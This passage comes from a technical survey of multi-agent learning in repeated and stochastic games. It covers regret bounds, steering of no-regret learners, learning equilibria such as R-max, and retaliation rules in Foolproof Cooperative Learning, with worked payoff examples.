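where $C$ measures how much the partner's policies vary and $L$ counts how often the partner switches policy. The agent needs to know neither number in advance. If the partner never stops changing, $C$ can be as large as order $K$, and the bound returns to $K^{2/3}$.

In November, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, explained why algorithms of this type do not improve on that rate. An example is a two-step game in which the agent reaches the same second-step state in every episode and has only one action there. Over a million episodes, the partner sets the loss in this state to 0 for the first 990,000 and to 1 for the last 10,000. If the agent estimates the loss by a running average, the estimate rises only from 0 to 0.01 during those last episodes. The estimated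 losses passed back to the first step therefore total at most 100, while the real losses total 10,000. Because the estimate lags behind the partner's change, it gives the agent no reason to avoid the state.

Forgetting old episodes faster reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. If the agent effectively remembers $W$ episodes, it loses about $W$ to lag and $K/\sqrt{W}$ to noise. These losses are equal at $W = K^{2/3}$, where the total loss is also $K^{2/3}$ up to a constant factor. The paper proves that the February algorithm's basic layer, with a fixed rate of epoch growth, can't achieve a loss of lower order.

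The November algorithm avoids the lag by maintaining a large collection of complete tables, each of which predicts the remaining loss at every state. Each table comes with its own policy. The agent shifts weight among the tables according to how well their predictions at successive steps fit together, and plays a mixture of their policies. Its empirical Nash-value regret is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$$

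against any partner, where $S$ now counts the states over all steps. No algorithm can improve on the dependence on $K$ and $A$, apart from logarithmic factors. The drawback is that the number of tables can be as large as $(HK+1)^S$. For a game with 5 steps, 10 states in all and a million episodes, that limit is about $10^{67}$, so nobody can run the algorithm as it stands. Whether an efficient algorithm can match its rate is an open question.

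Both bounds depend heavily on factors other than the number of episodes $K$. Counting $K$ alone, after a million episodes $K^{2/3}$ gives an average shortfall of 0.01 per episode and $\sqrt{K}$ gives 0.001, for payoffs per episode between 0 and 1. With 10 steps, 10 states at each step and 4 actions, and still ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound allows an average shortfall of 3.4 out of a possible 10 after a million episodes, and the newer one allows 6.3. The newer bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 40 million episodes. These are worst-case bounds, so actual shortfalls may be smaller, but neither bound guarantees much to an owner who needs protection within a few thousand episodes.

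### Safe agents that never cooperate

In the running example, minimax Q-learning and bandit learners both end up defecting for ever, and they satisfy their guarantees perfectly by doing so.

Requiring low external regret hinders cooperation more than requiring only a minimum payoff. Defection is always the best fixed action in hindsight, and cooperating earns 1 less per round, so an agent's external regret equals the number of times it cooperated. To keep that regret low, the agent must stop cooperating almost entirely. Two tit-for-tat players average −1 each, which is better than two low-regret learners do, yet each has the largest possible external regret. Unlike policy regret, external regret ignores the retaliation that defecting would have provoked.

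### Steering a learner

A partner that knows the agent's learning rule may also be able to profit from it while the agent's guarantee holds. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, such a partner can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any agent with low external regret. This value is the most the partner could earn per round by announcing a fixed mix of actions and letting the agent respond as well as it can. To approach it, the partner plays the mix until the agent has learned the best response.

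The agent can get more against many common learning rules. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, which has a small positive number, here 0.01, in the top left cell. The agent's payoff comes first.

| | Partner plays Top | Partner plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Left | 0.01, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Agent plays Mid | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| Agent plays Right | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

The partner wants the agent to play Right while the partner plays Bottom. If the partner commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the agent's best response is Mid, and the partner loses 2. If the partner commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff can't exceed 0. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

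Suppose the agent always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, and the partner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first 500, the totals for Left, Mid and Right are 5, −500 and 0. Five rounds of Bottom erase Left's lead, and the agent switches to Right. Mid is now the best response and gains 1 per round, but from −500 it catches up only at the end. The agent plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the partner collects about 990, an average of nearly 1 over all 1,000 rounds.

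The agent still earns about 0, its security value in this game, and no single action would have earned it more over the 1,000 rounds. Both guarantees hold, yet it has missed about 495 points available from Mid. The same strategy works against any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total payoff has fallen well behind. Multiplicative weights and common versions of the bandit algorithm EXP3 are mean-based. The damage is clearer in auctions, where a seller can steer a mean-based bidder into paying away its entire surplus, leaving it no better off than if it had stayed out (Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*).

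A stricter guarantee, low swap regret, prevents this. Swap regret is the most the agent could have gained by applying a fixed replacement rule $\phi$ to its own actions, for instance by playing Mid whenever it played Right:

$$\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u(\phi(a_t),b_t) - u(a_t,b_t)\right].$$

Here $u$ is the agent's payoff, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two players' actions in round $t$. In the example, this comes to about 495. Hartline explains that a learner with low swap regret keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it switches to Right, it starts a fresh record, in which Mid looks better almost immediately.

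Deng and colleagues prove that a partner can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. If the agent plays an action in many rounds, that action must be close to a best response to the partner's mix of actions in those rounds, or the agent would have gained by swapping it for another. The partner therefore earns about what it could have earned by committing to that mix, which is at most its Stackelberg value. When the agent has only two actions, as in the running example, low external regret implies low swap regret, so the same limit holds against any learner with low external regret. The partner's Stackelberg value in that example is −2, because the agent's best response to any commitment is to defect.

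The cap has several limits:

- It can take a long time to bind. Hartline gives a game in which the partner's Stackelberg value is 0, but an average swap regret of only 0.005 can let the partner earn 0.5 per round.
- It covers repeated matrix games. Games with several moves in sequence or with private information require stronger conditions.
- It protects a single learner. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, show that an outsider may still manipulate a group of independent learners that each have low swap regret. They construct a set of algorithms that prevents this, but it has to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and they give strong evidence that no efficient alternative exists.

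Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient method for steering a mean-based learner always earns within a small constant per round of the best possible payoff. This gives a designer little reassurance, because the result concerns near-optimal steering in large, specially built games, and the partner in the example above needed only one switch.

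Low swap regret is also not always the best choice. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, consider an agent that commits to a learning algorithm without knowing its partner's payoffs. The partner then responds to maximize its own payoff. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well for the agent for all possible partner payoffs and better for some. Every algorithm with low swap regret is Pareto-optimal, while multiplicative weights and similar algorithms are not in some games. But infinitely many other algorithms are Pareto-optimal too, and in some contract problems both sides gain when the agent uses an algorithm that its partner can steer.

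Their main tool is an algorithm's menu, the set of long-run frequencies of joint actions that a partner can bring about by playing against it. All algorithms with low swap regret share one menu, and in the running example it contains only outcomes in which the agent defects. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a designer can enlarge the menu by having the agent follow a schedule of moves agreed with its partner and switch permanently to its original algorithm if the partner departs from the schedule. If the schedule is mutual cooperation, a partner in the running example earns −1 by following it and at most −2 in the long run by departing from it. The agent remains safe and also earns −1, although its external regret grows by 1 every round. However, the agent must know its own payoffs and see its partner's moves, and the two must already have a schedule worth following.

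## Learning equilibrium: explore together, then cooperate or punish

Two agents without a schedule can work one out by exploring the game together. Brafman and Tennenholtz built an efficient learning equilibrium this way in 2002, and the proofs are in their 2004 journal version. Their agents try every joint action in an agreed order, use the observed payoffs to choose what to play from then on, and punish a partner that deviates. The algorithm assumes perfect monitoring, meaning both agents see both actions and both rewards in every round.

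### Exploring in a fixed order

Suppose each player has $k$ actions, listed in a fixed order, and a given pair of actions always produces the same payoffs. Player 1 plays its first action for $k$ rounds, then its second for $k$ rounds, and so on. During each block of $k$ rounds, Player 2 goes through its whole list once. After $k^2$ rounds, they have tried every joint action once.

The algorithm expects payoffs between 0 and a known maximum $R_{\max}$. Adding 3 to every payoff in the running example puts them between 0 and 3, with $V^c = 2$, $V^d = 3$ and $V^r = 1$. If cooperation happens to come first on both lists, exploration takes these four rounds:

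| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 3 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |

Each player earns 6, which is 2 less than they would have earned from four rounds of cooperation. In rounds 2 and 3, one player defects while the other cooperates, but neither agent mistakes this for cheating because the schedule calls for it. As long as the agents know the order of each other's lists, they can detect any departure immediately, even if they don't know which action is cooperation.

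Both agents now know the whole payoff table. Each computes a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, using a shared rule to choose one if there are several, and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium from then on. In the running example, both therefore defect forever and earn 1 per round.

A player can gain slightly by deviating. In round 3, player 2 is supposed to cooperate while player 1 defects. If player 2 defects instead, it earns 1 rather than 0, and punishment then holds it to about 1 per round, which it would have earned anyway. Brafman and Tennenholtz allow for such small gains through the $\varepsilon$ in their definition.

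### Punishing in a game not yet known

If a player deviates during exploration, its partner has to punish it before it knows all of the deviator's payoffs. The punisher keeps a table of these payoffs and optimistically enters 0, the lowest possible payoff, for every joint action that hasn't been tried. In each round, it plays the mix of actions that minimises the most the deviator could earn according to the table. If the resulting joint action is new, the punisher replaces the 0 with the payoff it saw. This is the same as playing a maximin strategy in a game where the punisher's payoff is $R_{\max}$ minus the deviator's.

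Suppose player 2 defects in round 1. Player 1 starts with a blank table, in which both of its actions look equally good, and happens to cooperate. Player 2 defects again and earns 3. The table now shows that player 2 can earn 3 when player 1 cooperates, but still shows 0 for both cells in which player 1 defects, so player 1 defects. Player 2 defects once more and earns 1. Defecting limits player 2 to 1, while cooperating could let it earn 3, so player 1 defects from then on. It can do this without learning what player 2 earns when both cooperate.

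The argument for the general case is short. Because the table never overstates the deviator's payoffs, the limit that the punisher computes from it is never above the true punishment value $V^r$. If the deviator earns more than this limit on average, it can only be because some of the play lands on untried cells, and each of these stops being untried the first time the players reach it. There are at most $k^2$ of them. Over $t$ rounds of punishment, the deviator's expected total is therefore at most

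$$tV^r + \sum_{\text{untried cells}} (\text{deviator's payoff in that cell}).$$

In the running example the sum is at most $2+3+0+1 = 6$, however long the punishment lasts. A deviator can delay the learning by avoiding some cells, but it then earns on average no more than the punishment value. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove a version for long blocks of rounds that holds with high probability, which is one reason their formal deadline is so late.

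Optimism works only if the assumed payoff is the lowest possible. In the original running example, where payoffs run from −3 to 0, a punisher that filled its table with zeros would be assuming the worst about every untried cell. After seeing player 2 earn 0 by defecting on a cooperator, it would have no reason to prefer defecting and might keep cooperating.

Bajaj and colleagues apply the same plan to fictitious play. Their agents first run fictitious play on artificial payoff tables, each with a single positive entry that makes the rule select the next joint action to explore, and then run it on the real payoffs. Since the rule is deterministic, each agent can compute what its partner should do next and punish any other action. The proof that no player gains by deviating requires that each player's partner can, by repeating a single action, limit that player to at most what it would get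 by following the algorithm.

All these algorithms punish permanently, so one faulty move can end cooperation for good. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012) therefore defines a stricter equilibrium, in which following the algorithms remains the best choice after any finite run of mistakes.

### Maximising the total payoff

In the Pareto efficient version, the agents explore as before but then play the joint action with the highest total payoff. In the running example this is mutual cooperation, with a total of 4. Mutual cooperation isn't a single-round equilibrium, so the threat of punishment now has to deter deviations in every round.

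If player 2 follows the algorithm, it earns 6 during exploration and 2 in each later round, or $2t-2$ over $t$ rounds. If it defects in round 1, it earns 3 in that round and then an expected total of at most $(t-1)+6$, or at most $t+8$ altogether. The punishment therefore makes defecting worse than following the algorithm by round 11 at the latest.

In many games the highest total leaves one player worse off than if it had refused to take part. Side payments can correct this, provided that an agent values money and reward alike. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the two players' payoffs under the plan and $v_1$ and $v_2$ for their security values. Player 1 should then pay player 2

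$$\frac{(e_1-v_1)-(e_2-v_2)}{2}$$

in each round, with a negative amount meaning that player 2 pays. Both players then gain equally over their security values.

Suppose the plan gives player 1 a payoff of 5 and player 2 a payoff of 0, while their security values are 1 and 2. Player 1 pays player 2 3, which leaves them with 2 and 3, so each gets 1 more than its security value. The proof sketch in the 2004 paper sets the payment at half the total gain, which is 1 here. Player 2 would then end up with 1, less than the 2 it could guarantee itself, so the payment has to follow the formula above.

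In the Chicken game discussed earlier, player 1 dares and player 2 yields, for payoffs of 4 and 1. Player 1 then pays 1.5 to player 2, so each gets 2.5, the same as they would average by taking turns. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma needs no payment, because both players gain the same amount.

With more than two players, everyone except the deviator has to punish together. If they can communicate, they can randomize their actions jointly, as a single punisher would. Without communication, Brafman and Tennenholtz can extend their result only to games in which a non-random punishment is harsh enough. The payoff table also grows exponentially with the number of players, and the players have to explore all of it.

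### Stochastic games and R-max

In a stochastic game, an action also affects which state comes next, so the agents can't just try each joint action once. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) extends optimism to this setting. Its algorithm plays two-player games in which the players' rewards add up to a constant. Punishing a deviator is also such a game if the punisher treats the deviator's losses as its own gains.

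The agent keeps a model with one entry for each state and pair of actions. At the start, every entry has the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ and leads to an imaginary state where the agent earns $R_{\max}$ for ever. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It computes the policy with the best guaranteed payoff over the next $T$ steps of the model.
2. It follows this policy for $T$ steps, or until it has visited some entry often enough to trust its data.
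3. It replaces that entry with the observed reward and the observed frequencies of the next states.

The agent never has to decide whether to explore. If a partner keeps it away from untried entries, the agent stays among entries it has modelled accurately and earns about what the model predicts. Whatever the partner does, for any small $\alpha$, either the agent's expected average reward over $T$ steps comes within $\alpha$ of the target, or the agent reaches an untried entry with probability at least $\alpha/R_{\max}$.

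The number of visits needed is polynomial but enormous. On a grid of nine cells, two players who can't share a cell have 72 possible joint positions. With five moves each, that makes 1,800 entries. For rewards between 0 and 1, $T=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the algorithm's formula requires about $2.4\times10^{13}$ visits to each entry. This is a worst case, and an agent could probably manage with far fewer.

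The guarantee is also weaker in games with bad states that the agent can't leave. The agent may enter such a state before it can know to avoid it, so the guarantee compares its earnings with what it could earn from the worst starting state. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider the result interesting mainly for games in which every state stays reachable.

Brafman and Tennenholtz build a learning equilibrium for stochastic games from several learning phases. The agents first learn the joint policy with the highest total reward. They then run R-max on each player's rewards in turn to find out how much each could secure alone. Finally, they play the joint policy, with side payments, and punish any deviation. Brafman and Tennenholtz aim for the highest total reward rather than a Nash equilibrium because no general theorem guarantees that average-reward stochastic games have one.

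The proof assumes perfect monitoring and a known mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps the best joint policy needs before its average reward settles near its long-run value. An agent in an unknown game is unlikely to know this number, so the standard remedy is to run the algorithm with $T=1$, then $T=2$, and so on, for longer each time. Once $T$ passes the true mixing time, every later phase does well and gradually makes up for the earlier losses. But $T$ never stops growing, so the computations eventually become exponentially long. A single-agent learner can often tell when its model is good enough and stop, but this is harder in a game because entries that have gone untried may be reached once the partner changes its behaviour.

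All these algorithms are model-based, whereas Jacq and colleagues later combined the same threat with Q-learning.

### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

Perfect monitoring is the most important assumption. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend it with settings where playing the game reveals some unknown feature to everyone, such as the speed of a shared resource. But they prove that efficient learning equilibria don't always exist when each agent sees its partner's actions and only its own rewards. The proof uses two games, written with player 1's payoff first.

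| Game 1 | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays Top | 6, 0 | 0, 100 |
| Player 1 plays Bottom | 5, −100 | 1, 500 |

| Game 2 | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays Top | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 plays Bottom | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so it can't tell from its own rewards which game it is playing. In Game 1, player 2 always does better with Right, and player 1's best reply is Bottom, so the only equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 500. In Game 2, player 2 always does better with Left, and player 1's best reply is Top, so the only equilibrium gives them 6 and 9.

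Suppose an efficient learning equilibrium exists for a class containing both games. It must lead to Top and Left in most rounds of Game 2, because player 1 can't average nearly 6 any other way, and to Bottom and Right in most rounds of Game 1, because only that cell gives player 2 its 500.

Now suppose the players are in Game 2, but player 2 behaves exactly as its algorithm would in Game 1. Player 1 sees the same actions and rewards as it would in Game 1, so they end up playing Bottom and Right. By deviating, player 2 earns 10 instead of 9, while player 1 drops from 6 to 1. Player 1 can't punish this, because it would then also punish an honest player 2 in Game 1.

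The proof depends on the requirement that both players reach their equilibrium payoffs. Bajaj and colleagues drop this requirement and still find classes of games in which, if agents can't see each other's payoffs, no algorithm keeps the gain from deviating within any constant factor.

A similar pretence works in the prisoner's dilemma. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, consider agents that see only their own actions and rewards and run an algorithm that always leads them to the highest total payoff. In their version of the dilemma, each player gets 0.5 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and the cooperator gets 0. Player 1 runs the algorithm but feeds it distorted rewards: 0.9 in place of 0.8, 0.02 in place of 0.5, 0.01 in place of 0.2, and 0 unchanged. Mutual cooperation now totals 0.52, and the highest total is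 0.9, when player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. The algorithm leads the players to that outcome, where player 1 actually earns 0.8 instead of 0.5. This would also work if the players could see each other's actions, because player 2 would still see exactly what it would see if the distorted rewards were real.

Sometimes an agent can exploit its partner by changing one parameter of its own learning algorithm. Shah and Marden examine a known algorithm in which an agent repeats its usual action while "content" and acts at random while "discontent", and higher rewards make it more likely to become content. If one agent uses a setting that makes it twice as reluctant to settle for low rewards, the group ends up maximising a total in which that agent's rewards count double. In the dilemma, this total is 1.5 for mutual cooperation and 1.6 when that agent defects on its cooperating partner, so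 the group learns to let it defect. The ordinary version also exploits a partner that always cooperates. It learns to defect because nothing it observes connects its own actions with the partner's loss.

### Games in which equilibria survive

These impossibility results concern broad classes of games. If the agents know that their game belongs to a narrower class, they may be able to infer enough about everyone else's rewards from their own.

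In a common-interest game, all players always receive the same reward. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that an efficient learning equilibrium then exists even if agents see neither the actions nor the rewards of others. Each agent plays at random for a while, remembers the highest reward it received and the action it was playing when that reward first appeared, and then repeats that action forever. Using the first occurrence ensures that the agents choose matching actions when several joint actions tie for the best reward. With two players and two actions each, the chance that 16 random rounds miss at least one joint action is at most about 4%. Afterwards, nobody has a reason to deviate, because everyone already gets the highest reward in the game. The agents need to know, at least roughly, how many actions each of them has.

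A two-player game is symmetric if exchanging the players' actions exchanges their payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved in 2005 that learning equilibria exist for such games, even when the players' interests conflict, if agents see each other's actions but not each other's rewards (recounted in Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2007, *Learning Equilibrium in Resource Selection Games*). An agent that has tried every joint action can infer its partner's payoffs from its own, since the partner earns from defecting on a cooperator what the agent earns from doing the same. The distorted rewards in Shah and Marden's proof describe an asymmetric game, so agents that know their game is symmetric can rule that game out.

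Punishing a partner that deviates before exploration ends is harder, because in any single round the agent sees only its own reward and not the deviator's. But in a symmetric game with two actions, the agent can still keep its partner from getting ahead by copying the partner's last move. This is tit-for-tat, except that the agent doesn't need to know which action is cooperation. The two players then take turns benefiting from the rounds in which their actions differ, so their total rewards never differ by more than the gap from one such round. In the long run, the partner therefore averages at most half of the highest combined payoff. It could have had that half by following the plan, if the plan alternates between the best joint action and its mirror image.

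Plain copying fails in games with more actions, such as rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent that knows the agent will copy its last move can always play whatever beats that move. Ablin and Cohen (2025), in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, credit Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz with showing in 2010 that an agent can still compete efficiently in any repeated symmetric two-player matrix game without seeing payoffs, as long as it sees its opponent's actions. Ablin and Cohen study a class of symmetric zero-sum games with many states to extend this result beyond matrix games.

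For more than two players, the 2005 result requires that any group can coordinate over a private channel. Ashlagi and colleagues avoid this requirement in resource selection games, where each player picks one resource, such as a server, and incurs a cost that never falls as more players pick it. Each player sees everyone's choices but only their own cost. The players first try each resource with every possible number of users. They then adopt the assignment with the lowest total cost and rotate roles so that everyone has the same average cost.

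If someone deviates, the others finish learning the costs, randomising some of their choices so that the deviator can't block them for long. They then settle into an equilibrium of the game without the deviator. The deviator incurs at least the highest cost that any player incurs in an equilibrium of the full game, whichever resource it joins. An equal share of the lowest total cost is never more than that, so the player gains nothing by deviating. The others don't have to choose deliberately harmful actions to enforce this.

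The method depends on the players being in similar positions. In more general congestion games, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and different players may have different sets available. An agent then can't always learn its partners' costs by trying their resources. *Learning Equilibria in Repeated Congestion Games* (Tennenholtz and Zohar, 2009) shows that some asymmetric congestion games have no learning equilibrium, not even an inefficient one.

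## Foolproof Cooperative Learning: cooperating and retaliating without a model

Foolproof Cooperative Learning, which Jacq and colleagues released in 2019 and revised in 2020, combines Q-learning with the threat of punishment. The agent learns a cooperative plan and a punishment for each partner at the same time, without a model of the game.

The algorithm is for symmetric repeated stochastic games, in which players who swap policies also swap average payoffs. A game is symmetric if all players have the same reward function and face the same transition rules. One example is an island whose resources are equally accessible to everyone, with each day or year as a stage. The agent needs perfect monitoring and a signal when each new stage begins.

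### What the agent learns

In a game with $N$ players, a Foolproof agent keeps $2N+1$ Q-tables, each with one entry for every state $s$ and joint action $a = (a_1,\dots,a_N)$. It keeps one table for cooperation and two for each player $j$, one for retaliation and one for defection.

The cooperation table $Q^c$ estimates the total reward of all players if they work together. When joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the agent makes the update

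$$Q^c(s,a) \leftarrow Q^c(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\sum_{j} r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^c(s',a') - Q^c(s,a)\Big].$$

This is ordinary Q-learning for an imaginary single agent that controls every player. The cooperative plan is to play the joint action with the highest Q-value in each state.

The retaliation table $Q^r_j$ estimates how much player $j$ can earn when all the others try to hold its payoff down:

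$$Q^r_j(s,a) \leftarrow Q^r_j(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_j + \gamma V^r_j(s') - Q^r_j(s,a)\right],$$

$$V^r_j(s') = \min_{\pi_{-j}}\max_{a_j}\sum_{a_{-j}}\pi_{-j}(a_{-j})\,Q^r_j(s',a_j,a_{-j}).$$

Here $a_{-j}$ is the actions of all players except $j$, and $\pi_{-j}$ is a probability distribution over them. This is minimax Q-learning from the attackers' side.

The defection table $Q^d_j$ estimates how much $j$ can earn by deviating while the others still cooperate:

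$$Q^d_j(s,a) \leftarrow Q^d_j(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_j + \gamma V^d_j(s') - Q^d_j(s,a)\right], \qquad V^d_j(s') = \max_{a_j} Q^d_j(s',a_j,a^c_{-j}),$$

where $a^c_{-j}$ is what the cooperative plan prescribes for the others in $s'$.

Both updates use player $j$'s own reward, as in the 2019 pseudocode. Jacq and colleagues' 2020 equations instead use the agent's own reward in the retaliation update and the total reward in the defection update, but these look like misprints. In the running example, the total is −2 if player $j$ cooperates with a cooperator and −3 if it defects, so the printed defection update would put the value of defecting at −2. Defection would then seem worse than cooperation, which has a value of −1, and the agent would calculate that no retaliation is needed.

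Each experience updates every table, so the agent keeps learning both how to cooperate and how to retaliate, whichever it is doing.

In the running example, each stage is a single move, so there is no later reward to count. The cooperation table converges to −2 for mutual cooperation, −3 when one player defects and −4 when both do. The retaliation and defection tables both converge to the partner's payoffs, but the agent uses them differently. To find $V^r$, it looks for the action that limits the partner's payoff most, which is defecting, and gets −2. To find $V^d$, it assumes it will cooperate and looks for the partner's best reply, which earns the partner 0. In longer games the two tables differ, because the value of a step depends on whether the others will go on to punish or cooperate.

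An agent has no reason to retaliate against itself, and the pseudocode updates only the tables for the other players, so in practice a Foolproof agent in a two-player game needs three tables rather than five.

### Sharing the gains by taking turns

The plan with the highest total may favour one player. Brafman and Tennenholtz corrected this with side payments, whereas Foolproof agents rotate roles. If the plan has a good role and a bad one, the players swap after every stage. With $N$ players, each moves to the next role after every stage and has held every role after $N$ stages.

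In a symmetric game, a payoff depends only on the role, so players who rotate through the roles each average $1/N$ of the highest total. No plan can give every player more, because the payoffs would then sum to more than the highest total. Rotation therefore makes the smallest payoff as large as possible.

To test this, Jacq and colleagues changed one number in the running example. A lone defector now earns 10 instead of 0.

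| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 10 |
| Agent defects | 10, −3 | −2, −2 |

The highest total is now 7, when one player defects and the other cooperates. If the players take turns defecting, each averages $V^c = (10-3)/2 = 3.5$, far better than the −1 from mutual cooperation. Each player is supposed to defect half the time, so the agent can recognise a deviation only by comparing each action with the plan for that stage.

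A deviator in this game can raise its average payoff from 3.5 to $V^d = (10-2)/2 = 4$ as long as its partner keeps to the plan. It already earns the maximum of 10 on its turn to defect, and on its turn to cooperate it can defect and earn −2 instead of −3. The defection update above doesn't include the rotation, so an implementation has to average over the roles to get the average of 4.

### The decision loop

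The agent keeps a counter for each partner, which shows how many retaliations that partner still has coming. At every step it does the following:

1. If all counters are at zero, it plays its current role in the cooperative plan, except at moments that a schedule shared by all Foolproof agents sets aside for random exploration.
2. If some partner $j$ has a positive counter, it plays its part in the harshest mix against $j$ and takes 1 off the counter.
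3. It observes everyone's actions and rewards and updates its tables.
4. If the step was not exploratory and $j$'s action departed from the plan, it adds $K_j$ to $j$'s counter.

The pseudocode lowers the counter after every step, although the calculation of $K_j$ counts whole stages. The two counts are the same in matrix games, where a stage is one step, but not in grid games.

### How many retaliations are enough

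Suppose a partner deviates once, suffers $K$ retaliations, and then does the same again. Over each cycle of $K+1$ stages it earns $V^d$ once and at most $V^r$ in each of the others. Deviating doesn't pay if

$$\frac{V^d + K V^r}{K+1} \leq V^c .$$

Multiplying by $K+1$ and collecting the terms in $K$ gives $K(V^c - V^r) \geq V^d - V^c$, so the smallest sufficient whole number is

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{V^d - V^c}{V^c - V^r} \right\rceil .$$

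The numerator is the gain from one deviation, and the denominator is the loss from one retaliation. In a symmetric game, $V^c$ is never below $V^r$. With two players, each can guarantee itself $V^r$. If both do so, both get at least that much, and the cooperative plan can't leave either of them worse off.

The table applies the formula to the matrix games in the 2020 experiments. In the version of Chicken used there, each player gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if both drive straight. If only one drives straight, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. The plan is for both to swerve.

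| Game | $V^c$ | $V^d$ | $V^r$ | $K$ | Deviator's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Chicken | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Turn-taking dilemma | 3.5 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

With the minimum number of retaliations, a deviator in the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken does exactly as well as a cooperator. Jacq and colleagues found that adding one more retaliation made their agent significantly more robust to selfish learners. They don't explain why, but the tie may be the reason. A learner that earns the same either way has no incentive to stop deviating, and a small error in the agent's estimates could make deviating profitable. With two retaliations, the deviator in the prisoner's dilemma averages $-4/3$.

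In rock-paper-scissors the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, so they gain nothing by cooperating. A partner can win 1 against any predictable plan, and no finite punishment cancels that gain, because even the harshest punishment leaves the partner with an average of 0. The formula for the punishment's length therefore divides by zero, and the agent retaliates forever by choosing at random. It loses nothing by doing so, since both players average 0, as they would by cooperating.

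In the turn-taking dilemma, a deviation reduces the deviator's payoff by more than the formula implies. Deviating is profitable only on the deviator's turn to cooperate, so the retaliation comes on the next turn, when the deviator would have earned 10. A partner that keeps deviating therefore averages −2 rather than 1.

The timing can also favor the partner. Suppose the game has a third action, grabbing, which earns 12 against a cooperator, who gets −10, and −5 against anyone else. A defector who meets a grabber gets −2. The best plan stays the same, $V^d$ rises to 5 and $K$ is still 1. A partner can now grab 12 whenever cooperating would earn it 10. The single retaliation falls on its next turn, when cooperating would have earned it only −3 and it can get −2 by defecting. The partner then averages 5, compared with 3.5 from cooperating. The formula treats all stages alike, but this partner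 times its grabs so that retaliation falls on the stages where it has the least to lose. A second retaliation would cover the whole rotation and cut the partner's average to 1.25.

### A partner that never stops defecting

The retaliation rule can be read in two ways, which differ in what happens if the partner defects again during a retaliation. In the running example, suppose the partner always defects, and the agent has already learned the game and uses $K=1$.

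On the first reading, defections during retaliation don't count. The agent cooperates and gets −3, retaliates and gets −2, and then returns to the plan and gets −3 again. It averages −2.5, which is below its security value of −2, while the partner averages −1. For any $K$, the averages are

$$-2 - \frac{1}{K+1} \;\text{ for the agent and }\; -2 + \frac{2}{K+1} \;\text{ for the partner}.$$

The partner does no better than it would by cooperating, so the condition for a learning equilibrium holds. But no finite number of retaliations makes the agent safe.

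On the second reading, which matches the 2019 pseudocode, every defection adds to the counter, including those during retaliation. The first defection sets the counter to 1. In each later round, the agent's retaliation subtracts 1 and the partner's new defection adds 1 back, so the agent never returns to cooperating. Both players get −2 in the long run, and the agent's only loss is 1 point in the first round.

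With $K=1$, this rule is tit-for-tat in the running example. It also breaks the tie the formula leaves, because a partner that alternates defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat averages only −1.5.

Combining the second reading with the extra retaliation creates a new problem. With $K=2$, each round of constant defection adds 2 to the counter and removes only 1, so after 100 rounds the counter stands at 101. A selfish learner that then tried cooperating would earn −3 in each of the next 101 rounds, and would probably give up long before the agent cooperated again. Jacq and colleagues chose finite retaliations so that selfish learners could still discover cooperation.

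The second reading doesn't guarantee safety in every game either. In Chicken, an agent that retaliates against a partner that never swerves earns 0 forever instead of the 1 it could guarantee by swerving.

The pseudocode also compares each action with the cooperative plan even when the player is retaliating. If one of three players defects, the other two punish it, and each then counts the other's punishment as a new defection. Two Foolproof agents would retaliate against each other endlessly after a single slip. A working implementation has to exempt the actions that retaliation requires from this comparison.

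### Friend-or-Foe Q-learning

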